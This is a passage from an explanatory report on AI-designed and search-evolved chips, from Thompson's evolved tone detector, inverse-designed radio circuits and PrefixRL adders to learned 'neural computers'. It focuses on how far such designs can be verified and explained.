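The agent also designed a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers, and tested it on 918,000 of the roughly 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible pairs of inputs. If all of these had been random, the 3/n rule would still allow an error rate of about three in a million, or nearly 3,000 mistakes a second at the unit's clock rate of 896 MHz. That many errors are unlikely, because the tests included inputs known to cause trouble in floating-point units. But engineers learned which inputs cause trouble from conventional designs, and a circuit with an unfamiliar structure could fail on inputs that nobody would think to test.

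So far the agent's circuits have remained familiar. It also designed an encryption unit for AES, a widely used standard, and a picture of the layout shows all 160 substitution boxes, the small tables central to the method. The FPGA version uses simple look-up tables for these boxes, and the 7-nanometre version breaks each one into many short pipeline steps. Krishna and colleagues present this as the agent's choice, but they had told it in their instructions that the tables would be too slow in the 7-nanometre version and that the boxes needed deep pipelining.

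*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey that covers VerTQ, states that the main limitation in evaluating such systems is that a finite set of tests does not fully cover the intended behaviour. Human review could catch some of what the tests miss, but Krishna and colleagues report that review has become the main bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the important constraints at the start. Engineers can read the agent's RTL, but a company that wants to use the agent's full speed will have a strong incentive to leave much of it unread.

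### Redwood, Frostbite and the missing silicon

Architect Labs has made the broadest claims for machine design. According to Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (2026), the start-up wants to speed up chip design, which takes about two years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Its first demonstration was Redwood, the accelerator that two architects specified to run language models on robots and other small devices. In *Redwood* (2026), the company reports that its system produced everything below the specification in under two weeks, including the tests, the formal proofs and the kernels (small programs that do the heavy computation). When the architects changed the specification, the system had a new version running on the FPGA within 48 hours.

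Architect Labs announced the design as "fully verified", a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Every block reached 95% coverage, which measures how much of the code, or how many of the situations on a list, the tests exercised. Coverage doesn't show whether the list was complete or whether the tests would have detected a wrong answer. The system also wrote the tests and proofs itself, and one of the checking tools is the company's own.

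The comparison with Nvidia is weaker still. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, points out that the company compared a measured Nvidia product with a projection of Redwood. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the underlying figures in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026):

| | Clock rate | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
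| Redwood on an FPGA, measured | 250 MHz | 12.1 | Not given |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, measured | 1,020 MHz | 28 | 2.59 W |
| Redwood on an 8 nm process, projected | Not given | 49 | 1.335 W |

The existing hardware is thus less than half as fast as Nvidia's. Redwood would reach about the projected speed if its clock rose to 1 GHz and everything else, including the memory, sped up proportionally. That may be achievable, but confirming it would require manufacturing the chip.

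The company also says that the FPGA version runs models with several billion parameters. *EdgeALM* (2026), which describes a competing accelerator, notes that Redwood's evaluation covers only a text model with 0.6 billion parameters. In another experiment, a Qwen model running on Redwood suggested improvements to Redwood's timing and kernels, some of which were useful. The company describes this as an early step towards recursive self-improvement, but the model worked within an existing design system and was far from redesigning the chip by itself.

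In November 2026 Architect Labs went further with Frostbite, a general-purpose processor. The company credits its agents with the architecture and instruction set as well as the circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. By contrast, VerCore and the Berkeley processor use RISC-V, which people designed, and two architects specified Redwood. People chose the programs Frostbite should run well and the criteria for judging it, according to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*.

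The agents chose an unusual way for Frostbite to compute, called interaction nets. A program is a graph, and each step replaces a connected pair of nodes according to a fixed rule. In the textbook version of addition, the number 5 is a chain of five "successor" nodes ending in a zero, and an "add" node joins this chain to the chain for 3. Each time the add node reaches a successor, the two swap places, and when it reaches the zero, both disappear. After six steps, a chain of eight successors is left. No two pairs overlap, so a machine can rewrite many at once, in any order, and get the same result. For a puzzle about placing five queens on a small chessboard, the company counted 3,183 steps, of which at most 262 had to run one after another, so about 12 could run at the same time on average.

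Frostbite appears to be a new combination of published ideas, and people can explain how it works. It has no conventional system of shared caches, which would puzzle an engineer who expected an ordinary processor, but the agents had read research papers, and interaction nets date from 1990. When a tile, one of the chip's small processing units, has no work, it takes some from a neighbour. Architect Labs says no person specified this behaviour, but programmers have used the technique, called work stealing, since the 1990s.

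Architect Labs claims its design has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a comparison core, which it says it cannot name for legal reasons. The ratio was 6.02 on the ten programs that the agents used for tuning and 3.83 on fifteen others. The company deserves credit for reporting the two separately. The figures come from a simulated 7-nanometre design, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

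A new instruction set also makes a design harder to check independently. VerCore's agent compared its core with Spike, which other people had written for other purposes, but Frostbite had nothing comparable. Its agents wrote a specification in the company's own language, which software translates into Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs. The Lean code for the chip's 31 blocks is more than 800,000 lines long. The software model and the RTL both derive from the same specification, so agreement between them can show that the agents built what they specified, but not that the specification meets the needs of the processor's users. To check that, someone has to read the specification or run a great deal of software on the machine.

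By November neither Redwood nor Frostbite had been manufactured, though the company was working towards having TSMC make Redwood. Small designs can reach a factory with less money. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a group of AI agents and submitted a formally verified neural network to a shared manufacturing run.

### A manufactured chip that AI helped to design

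OpenAI's Jalapeño accelerator has come much further. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in June, samples were already running language models in the company's laboratory at the intended clock rate and power. But people did far more of the design. OpenAI's engineers chose the architecture, Broadcom turned it into silicon, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped engineers explore implementations and speed up verification, and that AI optimised the arithmetic circuits to fit more computing power on the chip. Neither announcement gives figures for how much smaller or faster those circuits became. For software, the August results report that AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than programs by human experts on selected parts of one model.

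Arithmetic circuits are a sensible place to use AI because their correct behaviour is already known. When AI changes one, an equivalence check can compare the new version with the old, as long as the proof tool can handle the circuit, and nobody has to understand why the new version is better. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* reports that Google used an AI system called AlphaEvolve to simplify the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit in one of its processors.

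OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, partly thanks to this help, and believes this is the fastest any advanced chip has been developed. Other accounts date the project to 2024. Samples were in the laboratory by 24 June 2026 and factories need three or four months to make them, so the tape-out must have come by about March and the nine months must have started by the middle of 2025. The accounts are compatible because OpenAI may not count earlier work, such as studying workloads and settling on an architecture, as design. A summary line in the June announcement describes the nine months as "from design to production", but in August the company was still qualifying the chip for production. Without a comparable project that did not use AI, it is impossible to tell from the schedule how much time AI saved.

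OpenAI's performance results are better supported than Redwood's because they come from working chips and a public benchmark. OpenAI reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems at peak throughput, using each chip's rated power. But it ran the tests itself, and the results are weak evidence about how much AI contributed to the design, since the architecture could account for most of the gain.

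In the August announcement, OpenAI says it gave Jalapeño a clear and predictable structure so that both people and AI could program it. If AI systems also work better with regular structure, machine-designed hardware could keep some of the order of today's chips, and so stay closer to human concepts, even if no person ever had to read the design.

### How much companies hand over

Commercial tools range widely between optimising one step and designing a whole processor. Tom's Hardware describes the AI tools that the main EDA suppliers introduced in the early 2020s as optimisers for existing designs. Newer agents can run several tools in sequence, change the RTL and try again until they reach a target. How much freedom an agent has depends on what people give it at the start.

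| What people hand over | What they still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One step, such as placement | The design, its limits, and what to try next | Early AI tools from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens |
| An existing design to improve | The baseline, the goal and the tests | BLOOM |
| Requirements or an architectural specification | The outline of the architecture | VerCore, Redwood |
| A concept, with software that implements it | The device, the clock rate and the rough role of the block | VerTQ |
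| A set of programs to run well | The choice of programs and the scoring | Frostbite |

Companies selling these agents aim for the lower half of the table. Cognichip launched one in September 2026 and claims more than 40 customer projects, including work for Renesas and SiTime. In Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, chief product officer Stelios Diamantidis said engineers choose among architectures the system proposes, and the system writes and verifies the RTL. He called it "self-verified" and said designers would not have to become verification engineers. This is convenient for customers only if the system's tests aren't based on the same misunderstandings as its design.

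## Circuits found by search, and how far they can be explained

The language models behind VerCore and Frostbite had learned from human designs and research papers, which helps explain why engineers can recognise most of what they produced. A search program needs no such examples. It can start from random structures, measure how well each one performs and vary the best, as Hillis did with his sorting programs. Because it selects only for performance, nothing steers it towards structures an engineer would draw, and engineers have struggled to explain some of the results.

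### A tone detector with no clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, describes the best-known example, a circuit on an FPGA that tells two tones apart. The input is a square wave at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and the output should stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson supplied no clock or other timing components. A clock would have made the task easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks between one rise of the wave and the next. The circuit had only a corner of the chip with 100 logic cells, each of which passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long, and many people thought the task impossible.

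A string of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of all 100 cells. The program began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, and played it ten half-second bursts of sound, five at each frequency, in random order. An analogue circuit added up the output voltage over each burst, and the program calculated a score:

fitness = (1/10) × | k<sub>1</sub> × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k<sub>2</sub> × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

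Thompson chose the constants k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub>, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so it didn't matter which tone produced the high voltage. The program kept the best string unchanged. It made the other 49 by combining parents, favouring those with higher scores, and then flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

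Rewarding small improvements was important. In earlier experiments, Thompson's score counted only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, and those runs failed. In the successful run, the best of the first 50 circuits held its output at 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. After 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with wave shapes that Thompson expected a digital designer to find absurd. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, mostly because each circuit needed a five-second test.

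To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program pick cells at random, hold each one's output constant, and leave it that way if the score did not fall. He finished the job by hand, because some cells had effects too small for the program to detect. This left only 32 cells that he could not hold constant without making the circuit worse. Several of them had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant made the circuit much worse, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

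The chip's makers intended each cell to act as a logic gate, but a gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies voltages. Digital designers keep the voltages at 0 or 1 by following rules, such as letting signals feed back only on the tick of a clock. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the search could use anything the transistors did.

The circuit depended on the conditions in which it evolved. During the run, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output occasionally switched to the wrong voltage for a moment. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits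 on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, but he acknowledged that he could not expose them to every combination of conditions.

A search can also exploit things outside the chip. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, but got a circuit that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer instead. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reported that even their oscillators that worked as intended often could not be understood when analyzed later.

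### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson and Layzell had already tried hard to explain the tone detector in 1999. They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. It contains several feedback loops, which break the rules of digital design. But an AND gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0, and when the tone's wave is high, gates of this kind cut nearly all the loops. Those parts of the circuit settle to fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds. One loop next to the output stays closed but only holds its value.

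The circuit's output changes only when the input wave falls, and it reaches the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. The wave stays high for 500 microseconds in the slower tone and 50 microseconds in the faster one, so the circuit responds to the length of a pulse during which it seems to do nothing. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it. The chip's power consumption dropped to its idle level during the pulse. They also connected internal signals to an outside pin one at a time and built a detector for very short pulses, but found no activity.

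Thompson and Layzell did work out what happens after the pulse. One group of cells begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ according to how long the pulse lasted. The remaining cells turn this difference into a steady output, by a process that the researchers understood in detail and could simulate. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of these signals and affect how long the signals are delayed.

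They never found out what makes the oscillation start differently. They guessed that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. Neither a simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy they built from separate small chips could tell the tones apart.

Thompson and Layzell could not say how the timing in Thompson's circuit worked, but they knew enough to conclude that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. A circuit with feedback can run normally for a long time and then change its behaviour, which a test of a few seconds would probably miss. But the high half of each input wave forces Thompson's circuit into a fixed logic state at least a thousand times a second. An engineer who wants to use an unexplained circuit may need answers to only a few questions of this kind.

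Formal verification would not have helped, because a proof applies to a model of a circuit, and digital proof tools use a model made of ideal gates, which leaves out effects such as stray capacitance. Even a more detailed model of Thompson's circuit failed at the task in simulation. Anyone who wanted to use the circuit would have to test it on every chip and across the full range of temperatures, which makes it harder to check than any of the processors in the previous sections.

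### Radio chips drawn pixel by pixel

Radio engineers cannot exclude this kind of physics, because they work with it directly. At tens of gigahertz, the shape of a piece of metal on a chip determines which signals pass through it. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes the usual method as starting from a known arrangement of elements and adjusting it through repeated simulation or an expert's experience. In inverse design, the engineer specifies the behaviour and a program searches for a shape that produces it.

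Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras did this without a template (Emir Ali Karahan et al., *Nature Communications*, 2024). They divided a small square of the chip into pixels, each either metal or empty. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of the work, the squares ranged from 10 by 10 pixels (200 micrometres wide) to 25 by 25 (500 micrometres wide). At the same scale, a 300-micrometre square has 225 pixels and therefore 2<sup>225</sup> possible patterns, or about 5 × 10<sup>67</sup>.

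The target is a set of scattering parameters. For each frequency, these describe how much of a wave entering at one port comes out at each port, and how far its timing shifts. A simulator can calculate them for any pattern from the laws of electromagnetism, but it is too slow for a search that tries thousands of patterns. The group therefore simulated a training set of patterns and trained a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, to predict the parameters from a picture of the pattern.

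The search resembles Thompson's, but it uses the network's predictions instead of measurements. The program generates 4,000 random patterns, predicts how each will behave, and holds tournaments to select those closest to the target. It randomly changes the winners to produce another 4,000, then repeats. Once the network was trained, this took about six minutes for a 300-micrometre design, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

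The group had some of the designs manufactured, and their measured performance was similar to the predictions. One compact amplifier from the same line of work kept its gain above half the peak value from 23.6 to 37.3 GHz, a range equal to 45% of its centre frequency. In a Princeton press release carried by Wireless Design Online (2025), Sengupta called the structures complex and random-looking, and said "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

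This remark, which press reports emphasized, needs some interpretation. The physics of the circuit is fully known, and a simulator can calculate the currents and fields anywhere in the pattern. In Thompson's circuit, part of the physics was unknown. What engineers lack here is a shorter explanation that would tell them, without a simulation, what each piece of metal is for or what would happen if they removed it. A ZME Science article raises the concern that engineers will therefore find it hard to predict how such circuits behave under all conditions.

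That worry is mostly misplaced for the metal structures alone. They are linear, so their response to two signals together is the sum of their responses to each. Once engineers have measured a structure's scattering parameters across a band of frequencies, they can calculate its response to any signal in that band, however odd the metal pattern looks. Linearity reduces an endless set of inputs to a manageable one, much as the zero-one principle does for sorting. The worry is more reasonable for a complete amplifier, because transistors are not linear at high power and the amplifier can start to oscillate by itself. Engineers therefore have to test it at many power levels and temperatures.

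Wilkins reports in *AI Designed an Alien Chip That Works, But Experts Can't Explain Why* that the method produced faulty designs as well as effective ones, and Sengupta said that human designers still had to correct for pitfalls. The neural network is one likely source of error, because a program that keeps the best of 4,000 predictions will tend to select patterns that the network overrates. A full simulation of the selected pattern can catch this before anyone pays to manufacture it.

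Since then the group has automated more of the process. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) summarises an article in which Sengupta describes a program that learns by playing against itself, like the Go program AlphaGo Zero. A diffusion model, a network that gradually turns random noise into an image, then takes about six minutes to produce a structure ready for fabrication. By Toohey's account, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You more modestly claims that the layouts matched, and sometimes outperformed, those of experienced engineers. IEEE IMS's *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, covers the whole process from specification to layout file.

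The strangeness may also be adjustable. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on generating radio circuits, cites a 2026 conference paper from Sengupta's group whose title includes the phrase "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". With such a control, a company could find out how much performance it would lose by choosing a circuit its engineers can understand.

The strangeness of these circuits probably depends more on how freely a program may arrange the metal than on which algorithm it uses. Neural networks are not the cause, as a search method at the University of Southern California uses neither a neural network nor training data. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) credits it with new power amplifiers for car radar and high-speed wireless. By contrast, *Alpha-RF* (2026) describes a neural system for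 radio filters whose creators see "expert-like design intuitions" in its work. The approach also works for light. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reported in August 2026 that an algorithm had produced three components for optical chips, up to 500 times smaller than conventional ones.

### Unfamiliar adders that are easy to check

In digital design, engineers can restrict a search so that every candidate is correct and candidates differ only in properties such as size and speed. Nvidia's PrefixRL does this for adders, searching for better ways to group the carry calculations. An engineer who types a plus sign in the design code leaves that choice to the synthesis program.

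Under the textbook rule for carries, a column generates a carry if both its bits are 1, stops any incoming carry if both are 0, and passes it on if they differ. The columns in 5 + 3 behave as follows.

| Column, from the right | Bit of 5 | Bit of 3 | Effect on the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | Generates |
| Second | 0 | 1 | Passes on |
| Third | 1 | 0 | Passes on |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | Stops |

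Neighbouring columns can be joined into a group that behaves like a single column. If G means "generates" and P means "passes on", a group with a left part L and a right part R follows two rules:

G = G<sub>L</sub> or (P<sub>L</sub> and G<sub>R</sub>)

P = P<sub>L</sub> and P<sub>R</sub>

Joining the third and second columns gives a group that passes on a carry, and joining that group to the first column gives a group that generates one. Starting with the second and first columns gives the same result. A carry enters the fourth column, and the sum is 1000, or eight.

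The order of joining affects the circuit's size and speed but not the sum. There are about 9 × 10<sup>34</sup> orders for the last carry of a 64-bit adder alone, and the other carries can share parts of the work. People have published a handful of standard arrangements. PrefixRL adds or removes one joining step at a time, repairs the arrangement if needed so that it still covers every column, and has a synthesis program build the circuit. It then learns from the resulting changes in area and delay, a method known as reinforcement learning.

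In 2022, Rajarshi Roy, Jonathan Raiman and Saad Godil of Nvidia reported a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool at the same speed. Training for 64-bit adders took more than 32,000 GPU hours. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, according to *AI Reinvents Chip Design* in Communications of the ACM. In the same article, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says that such tools sometimes find "bizarre ideas" that work.

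The adders look bizarre, but they add correctly for the same reason as any textbook adder, which is that the order of joining doesn't affect the result. Nobody can explain in a few words why one particular arrangement takes up so little space, but this is harmless because engineers can measure area and delay. They can also check that the circuit is equivalent to a simple adder, in case the program that built it made a mistake.

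Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made a more modest change, removing some unnecessary bits from the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. The system uses language models to propose edits to code, then scores the results and builds on the best. Google's chip designers confirmed that the edited circuit still gave the right results. Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who described the system in 2025, acknowledged that the synthesis tools had independently found the same improvement. The edited Verilog is also short enough to read, so this circuit isn't puzzling in the way the radio chips are.

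AlphaChip, Google's placement program, decides only where the blocks of a chip go. An odd placement can make the wires too long or the chip too slow, but it doesn't change what the logic computes, and the standard timing checks still apply. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, found that older placement methods often did better, and Google replied that the group had not trained the program properly. The dispute is about the quality of the placements, and neither outcome would make the chips harder to verify.

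Shawn Blanton of Carnegie Mellon University told Communications of the ACM that digital chips suit machine learning better than analogue ones because they are easier to simulate and engineers describe them in structured languages. The same features make the results easier to check. A company could therefore let a program search very widely inside a digital block, provided the block follows the usual clocking rules and somebody has already defined its function.

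### Recovering a design from its gates

If a program designed a circuit but left no documents explaining it, engineers would have to reconstruct the design from the circuit itself. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested one way to do this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied methods from brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that people understand completely. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and traced its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could record the activity of every one, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain's cells. They studied the chip's behaviour as it started up three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

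Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study damage to a small part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the rest affected only one or two games. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed were not specialized for that game. They belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which the other games did not depend on in the same way. They also found transistors whose switching followed the brightness of a pixel on the screen, although these had no special role in producing it. Another method picked out the processor's clock signals, but none of the methods recovered the division into registers, decoder and arithmetic unit that an engineer would draw.

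Thompson's experiment of holding cells constant was similar, and it also identified the cells that mattered without explaining them. He and Layzell made progress when they assumed that the circuit was digital and looked for places where this assumption failed. A hypothesis about how the circuit might work was more useful than further measurements.

People who reverse-engineer chips have such a hypothesis from the start, because they know what human designers usually build. They remove the chip's layers one by one, photograph each, match the shapes to standard cells and trace the wires. This gives them a netlist with no names, comments or division into units. Software then looks for familiar structure. For example, the 32 one-bit stores in a 32-bit register usually share control signals and pass data to the same places, which helps the software identify the register.

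Software does this first step very well. Nils Albartus, Max Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) tested *DANA*, which groups one-bit stores into registers, on nine designs, including the open security chip OpenTitan, and reported almost perfect recovery. The logic between the registers is more difficult. Pramod Subramanyan and colleagues (2014) identified the function of roughly half to nine-tenths of the gates, depending on the design. Lilas Alrahis and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network, *GNN-RE*, to assign each gate to a type of unit, such as an adder or a multiplier, and reported an average accuracy of 98.8%.

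Even at 98.8% accuracy, the software would mislabel about 50,000 of the 4.3 million gates in the processor core that Cheng and colleagues generated, more than enough to hide a small malicious circuit. When the labels are correct, an engineer may know that a block is an adder without knowing why the chip adds at that point. The software was also trained and tested on human designs with textbook parts, so it may be less accurate on other circuits.

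These methods can still work on an unfamiliar arrangement. If software can isolate one of Nvidia's adders and guess what it does, an equivalence check can confirm the guess regardless of the joining order. VerCore should also be fairly easy to analyze, because its agent used a standard pipeline and textbook parts. People chose the registers in the generated core, so a program like *DANA* would probably find them, but much of the logic between them may not divide into units that have names. Thompson's circuit has no clock or registers, and a netlist would omit the stray physical effects the circuit needs to work.

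## Computers whose operation is learned by a neural network

In *Neural Computers*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose training a neural network to behave like a whole computer, and they report two early prototypes. No program or circuit diagram would describe what such a machine does when someone opens a file or adds two numbers. It would also lack a task as simple as that of Thompson's tone detector, which he could state in one sentence and test by measurement.

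### Drawing the next screen

An ordinary computer has separate parts for computing, memory and display. In a neural computer, a single array of numbers, the state, serves all of these purposes. At each step t, the network updates the state h from the current screen x and the user's input u, then produces the next screen:

h<sub>t</sub> = F(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, u<sub>t</sub>)

x<sub>t+1</sub> ~ G(h<sub>t</sub>)

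F and G are parts of the trained network. The ~ means G assigns probabilities to possible screens and the machine picks one at random. Suppose a Python session shows `5 + 3` and the user presses Enter. An ordinary computer sends 5 and 3 through an adder and displays the answer. The neural computer has to produce a picture with an 8 in the right place, and nothing in its structure requires it to add the numbers first.

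Zhuge and colleagues built both prototypes on Wan2.1, a video-generation model that can turn a still image into a short video. The terminal prototype follows the formula only loosely, since it receives the first screen and a written description or script of the whole session, then generates the next few seconds of video. The team trained one version on about 1,100 hours of public terminal recordings, cut into 824,000 clips, and another on about 128,000 scripted sessions. The desktop prototype also receives mouse movements and key presses. Its training data came from a Linux desktop and included 1,400 hours of random activity and 110 hours in which Anthropic's Claude pursued set goals. Training on Claude's activity produced better results than training on the random activity.

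The terminal screens look convincing, but much of the text is wrong. On a scale where 1 means every character is correct, the scripted version scored 0.54, and 31% of lines matched exactly. The prototype did far worse at arithmetic, solving 4 of 100 problems, compared with 2 for Google's Veo 3.1 and 71 for OpenAI's Sora 2. More detailed prompts raised the prototype's score to 83, but Zhuge and colleagues do not count this as arithmetic, because a prompt can contain hints or even the answer, which the model then only has to draw. About half of the training descriptions for these problems had included the correct answer. Sora 2 may have had similar help, if a language model worked out the answers before the video model drew them.

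The desktop prototype's best score also calls for caution, because it mostly shows that the model can copy an arrow into a scene. When the model received the cursor's position only as coordinates, it drew the cursor correctly 8.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 98.7% after the team used ordinary software to draw an arrow at each recorded position and gave the model those pictures as well.

Neither prototype has been scored on long sessions. The clips last about five seconds, and all the input came from logs, so no user could react to the models' mistakes. Zhuge and colleagues expect video models to quickly get better at reasoning but doubt that scaling up today's models will make them reliable enough.

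### Four conditions for a complete machine

The long-term goal is what Zhuge and colleagues call a completely neural computer, which must meet four conditions. One is that it must be Turing complete, meaning that for any computation a program can describe, some starting state would make the machine carry it out exactly. This requires memory that can grow without limit, which no network of fixed size has and, strictly speaking, no laptop has either. Another is that it must be universally programmable, so that a user can install any such computation through ordinary input and run it again later.

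The next condition is that the machine keeps behaving the same way unless someone deliberately reprograms it. The last, which is more an ambition than a test, is that it should have advantages over conventional computers, such as accepting examples or plain instructions as programs.

Consistent behaviour matters most for checking the machine, because test results remain valid only if later use leaves the machine's functions unchanged. On an ordinary computer, an engineer can check this by comparing the program files before and after use. In a neural computer, installed routines and working data share the same constantly changing state, so a comparison would show that the numbers had changed, but not whether the machine now did anything differently. Zhuge and colleagues therefore want a strict separation between running the machine and updating it, with records that people can replay and roll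 back. They suggest that gates inside the network might achieve this, but their prototypes do not yet do so.

### NeuralOS and the missing folder

An earlier system, *NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025), offers some evidence on memory. It was trained to imitate an Ubuntu desktop with four applications, and its design loosely follows a real operating system. A recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size state from one step to the next, keeps track of things like open windows, and a second network draws the screen. Unlike the newer prototypes, NeuralOS responds to a live user, at 18 frames per second on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor.

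To test NeuralOS's memory, Rivard and colleagues created a folder, closed the file manager and reopened it later. The folder was there in 52% of trials after 64 frames and in 62% after 256 frames, or about 17 seconds. When nobody had created a folder, one appeared in at most 3% of trials. The training examples for this task had a delay of only eight frames, so the network had learned something more general than a fixed pause. Even so, a computer that loses 38% of new folders within 17 seconds would be useless for work. NeuralOS has no disk, so the folder exists only in the network's state.

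Rivard and colleagues also tested NeuralOS on 730 moments when the screen changed substantially, such as when an application opened. They sorted these changes into 73 types. NeuralOS produced the right type 37.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% if it had always given the same answer. It handled typed characters poorly. Yet when people watched real and generated clips of up to 20 seconds side by side, they picked out the real desktop only slightly more often than chance. Looking right for 20 seconds is therefore very weak evidence that such a machine works.

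Small error rates also add up over a session. If a learned computer handled each change correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of handling 100 changes without a mistake.

### Knowledge that dies with the hardware

Anyone with the file of numbers NeuralOS learned can run the same system on another processor. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving up this portability. In what he called mortal computation, a network learns on one physical device and makes use of that device's peculiarities. The learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", according to a passage quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), and the knowledge is lost when the device fails.

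The main attraction is lower energy use. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) says that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips uses nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on the data. A device that computes inside its memory avoids most of this power use. The paper's example is a grid of memristors, components whose electrical conductance depends on the current that has passed through them, so each can store a number. Each memristor passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up in a shared wire. With voltages of 5 and 3 and two memristors of conductance 1, the total current is 8.

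Real components are less exact. Suppose the first memristor always conducts 0.10 less than its setting and the second 0.05 more. A learning procedure that adjusted the settings until the sums were correct would arrive at 1.10 and 0.95, and nobody would have to measure the faults. But on a chip without those faults, the same settings would give 5 × 1.10 + 3 × 0.95 = 8.35 instead of 8. Thompson's tone detector had a similar problem when he moved it to another chip.

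The usual method of training networks works backwards through a mathematical model of every step, so it is hard to use when nobody knows exactly what the device does. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes one of several alternatives that only run the network forwards, and suggests that analogue chips would suit it. The connections in that paper's network are simulated, however. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* can define mortal computation only negatively, as computation that cannot be separated from its hardware, and it remains mostly a proposal.

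### What the learned machines rest on

None of these systems comes close to a computer with no human-designed part.

| | Hardware | What people chose | What the network learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Computers | Conventional processors | A video model's structure and how user input enters it | Recordings of Linux terminals and desktops |
| NeuralOS | Conventional processors | Separate networks for state and display | Recordings of an Ubuntu desktop, some of them edited |
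| Mortal computation | A physical device, such as a memristor grid | The device's layout and the learning procedure | Examples or rewards that people supply |

The prototypes learned to imitate recordings of windows, menus and commands that people had designed, much as the core generated by Cheng and colleagues copied an existing instruction set.

The two prototypes are also, strictly speaking, ordinary programs. Their learned numbers are stored in a file, and conventional processors multiply and add them according to exact rules. Engineers can verify those processors with the usual methods, and could in principle calculate every screen by hand. Those checks would only confirm that the arithmetic was right, not that the screen should show an 8.

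### Checking a machine that has no exact specification

Engineers check an ordinary chip against an exact specification, such as a reference model or the instruction set. A learned desktop's closest equivalent is a collection of recordings, which is a poor substitute.

A recording shows one acceptable outcome, but there may be many. In one of Rivard and colleagues' examples, a screenshot window had closed in the recording but was still open on the generated screen. Both were valid because the real program takes a variable time to close the window. Some of the mismatches behind the 37.7% score may therefore not be errors. A tester who allowed for delays would have to decide how long a delay is acceptable, and so would start writing the missing specification.

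Recordings also leave out things that users rarely do. When Rivard and colleagues trained only on sessions by an AI agent, the model learned to close a window as soon as the cursor approached the close button, even without a click. The agent had presumably almost always clicked once it got there. A test based on the same sessions could have missed the fault. The team corrected it by adding random mouse movements to the training data.

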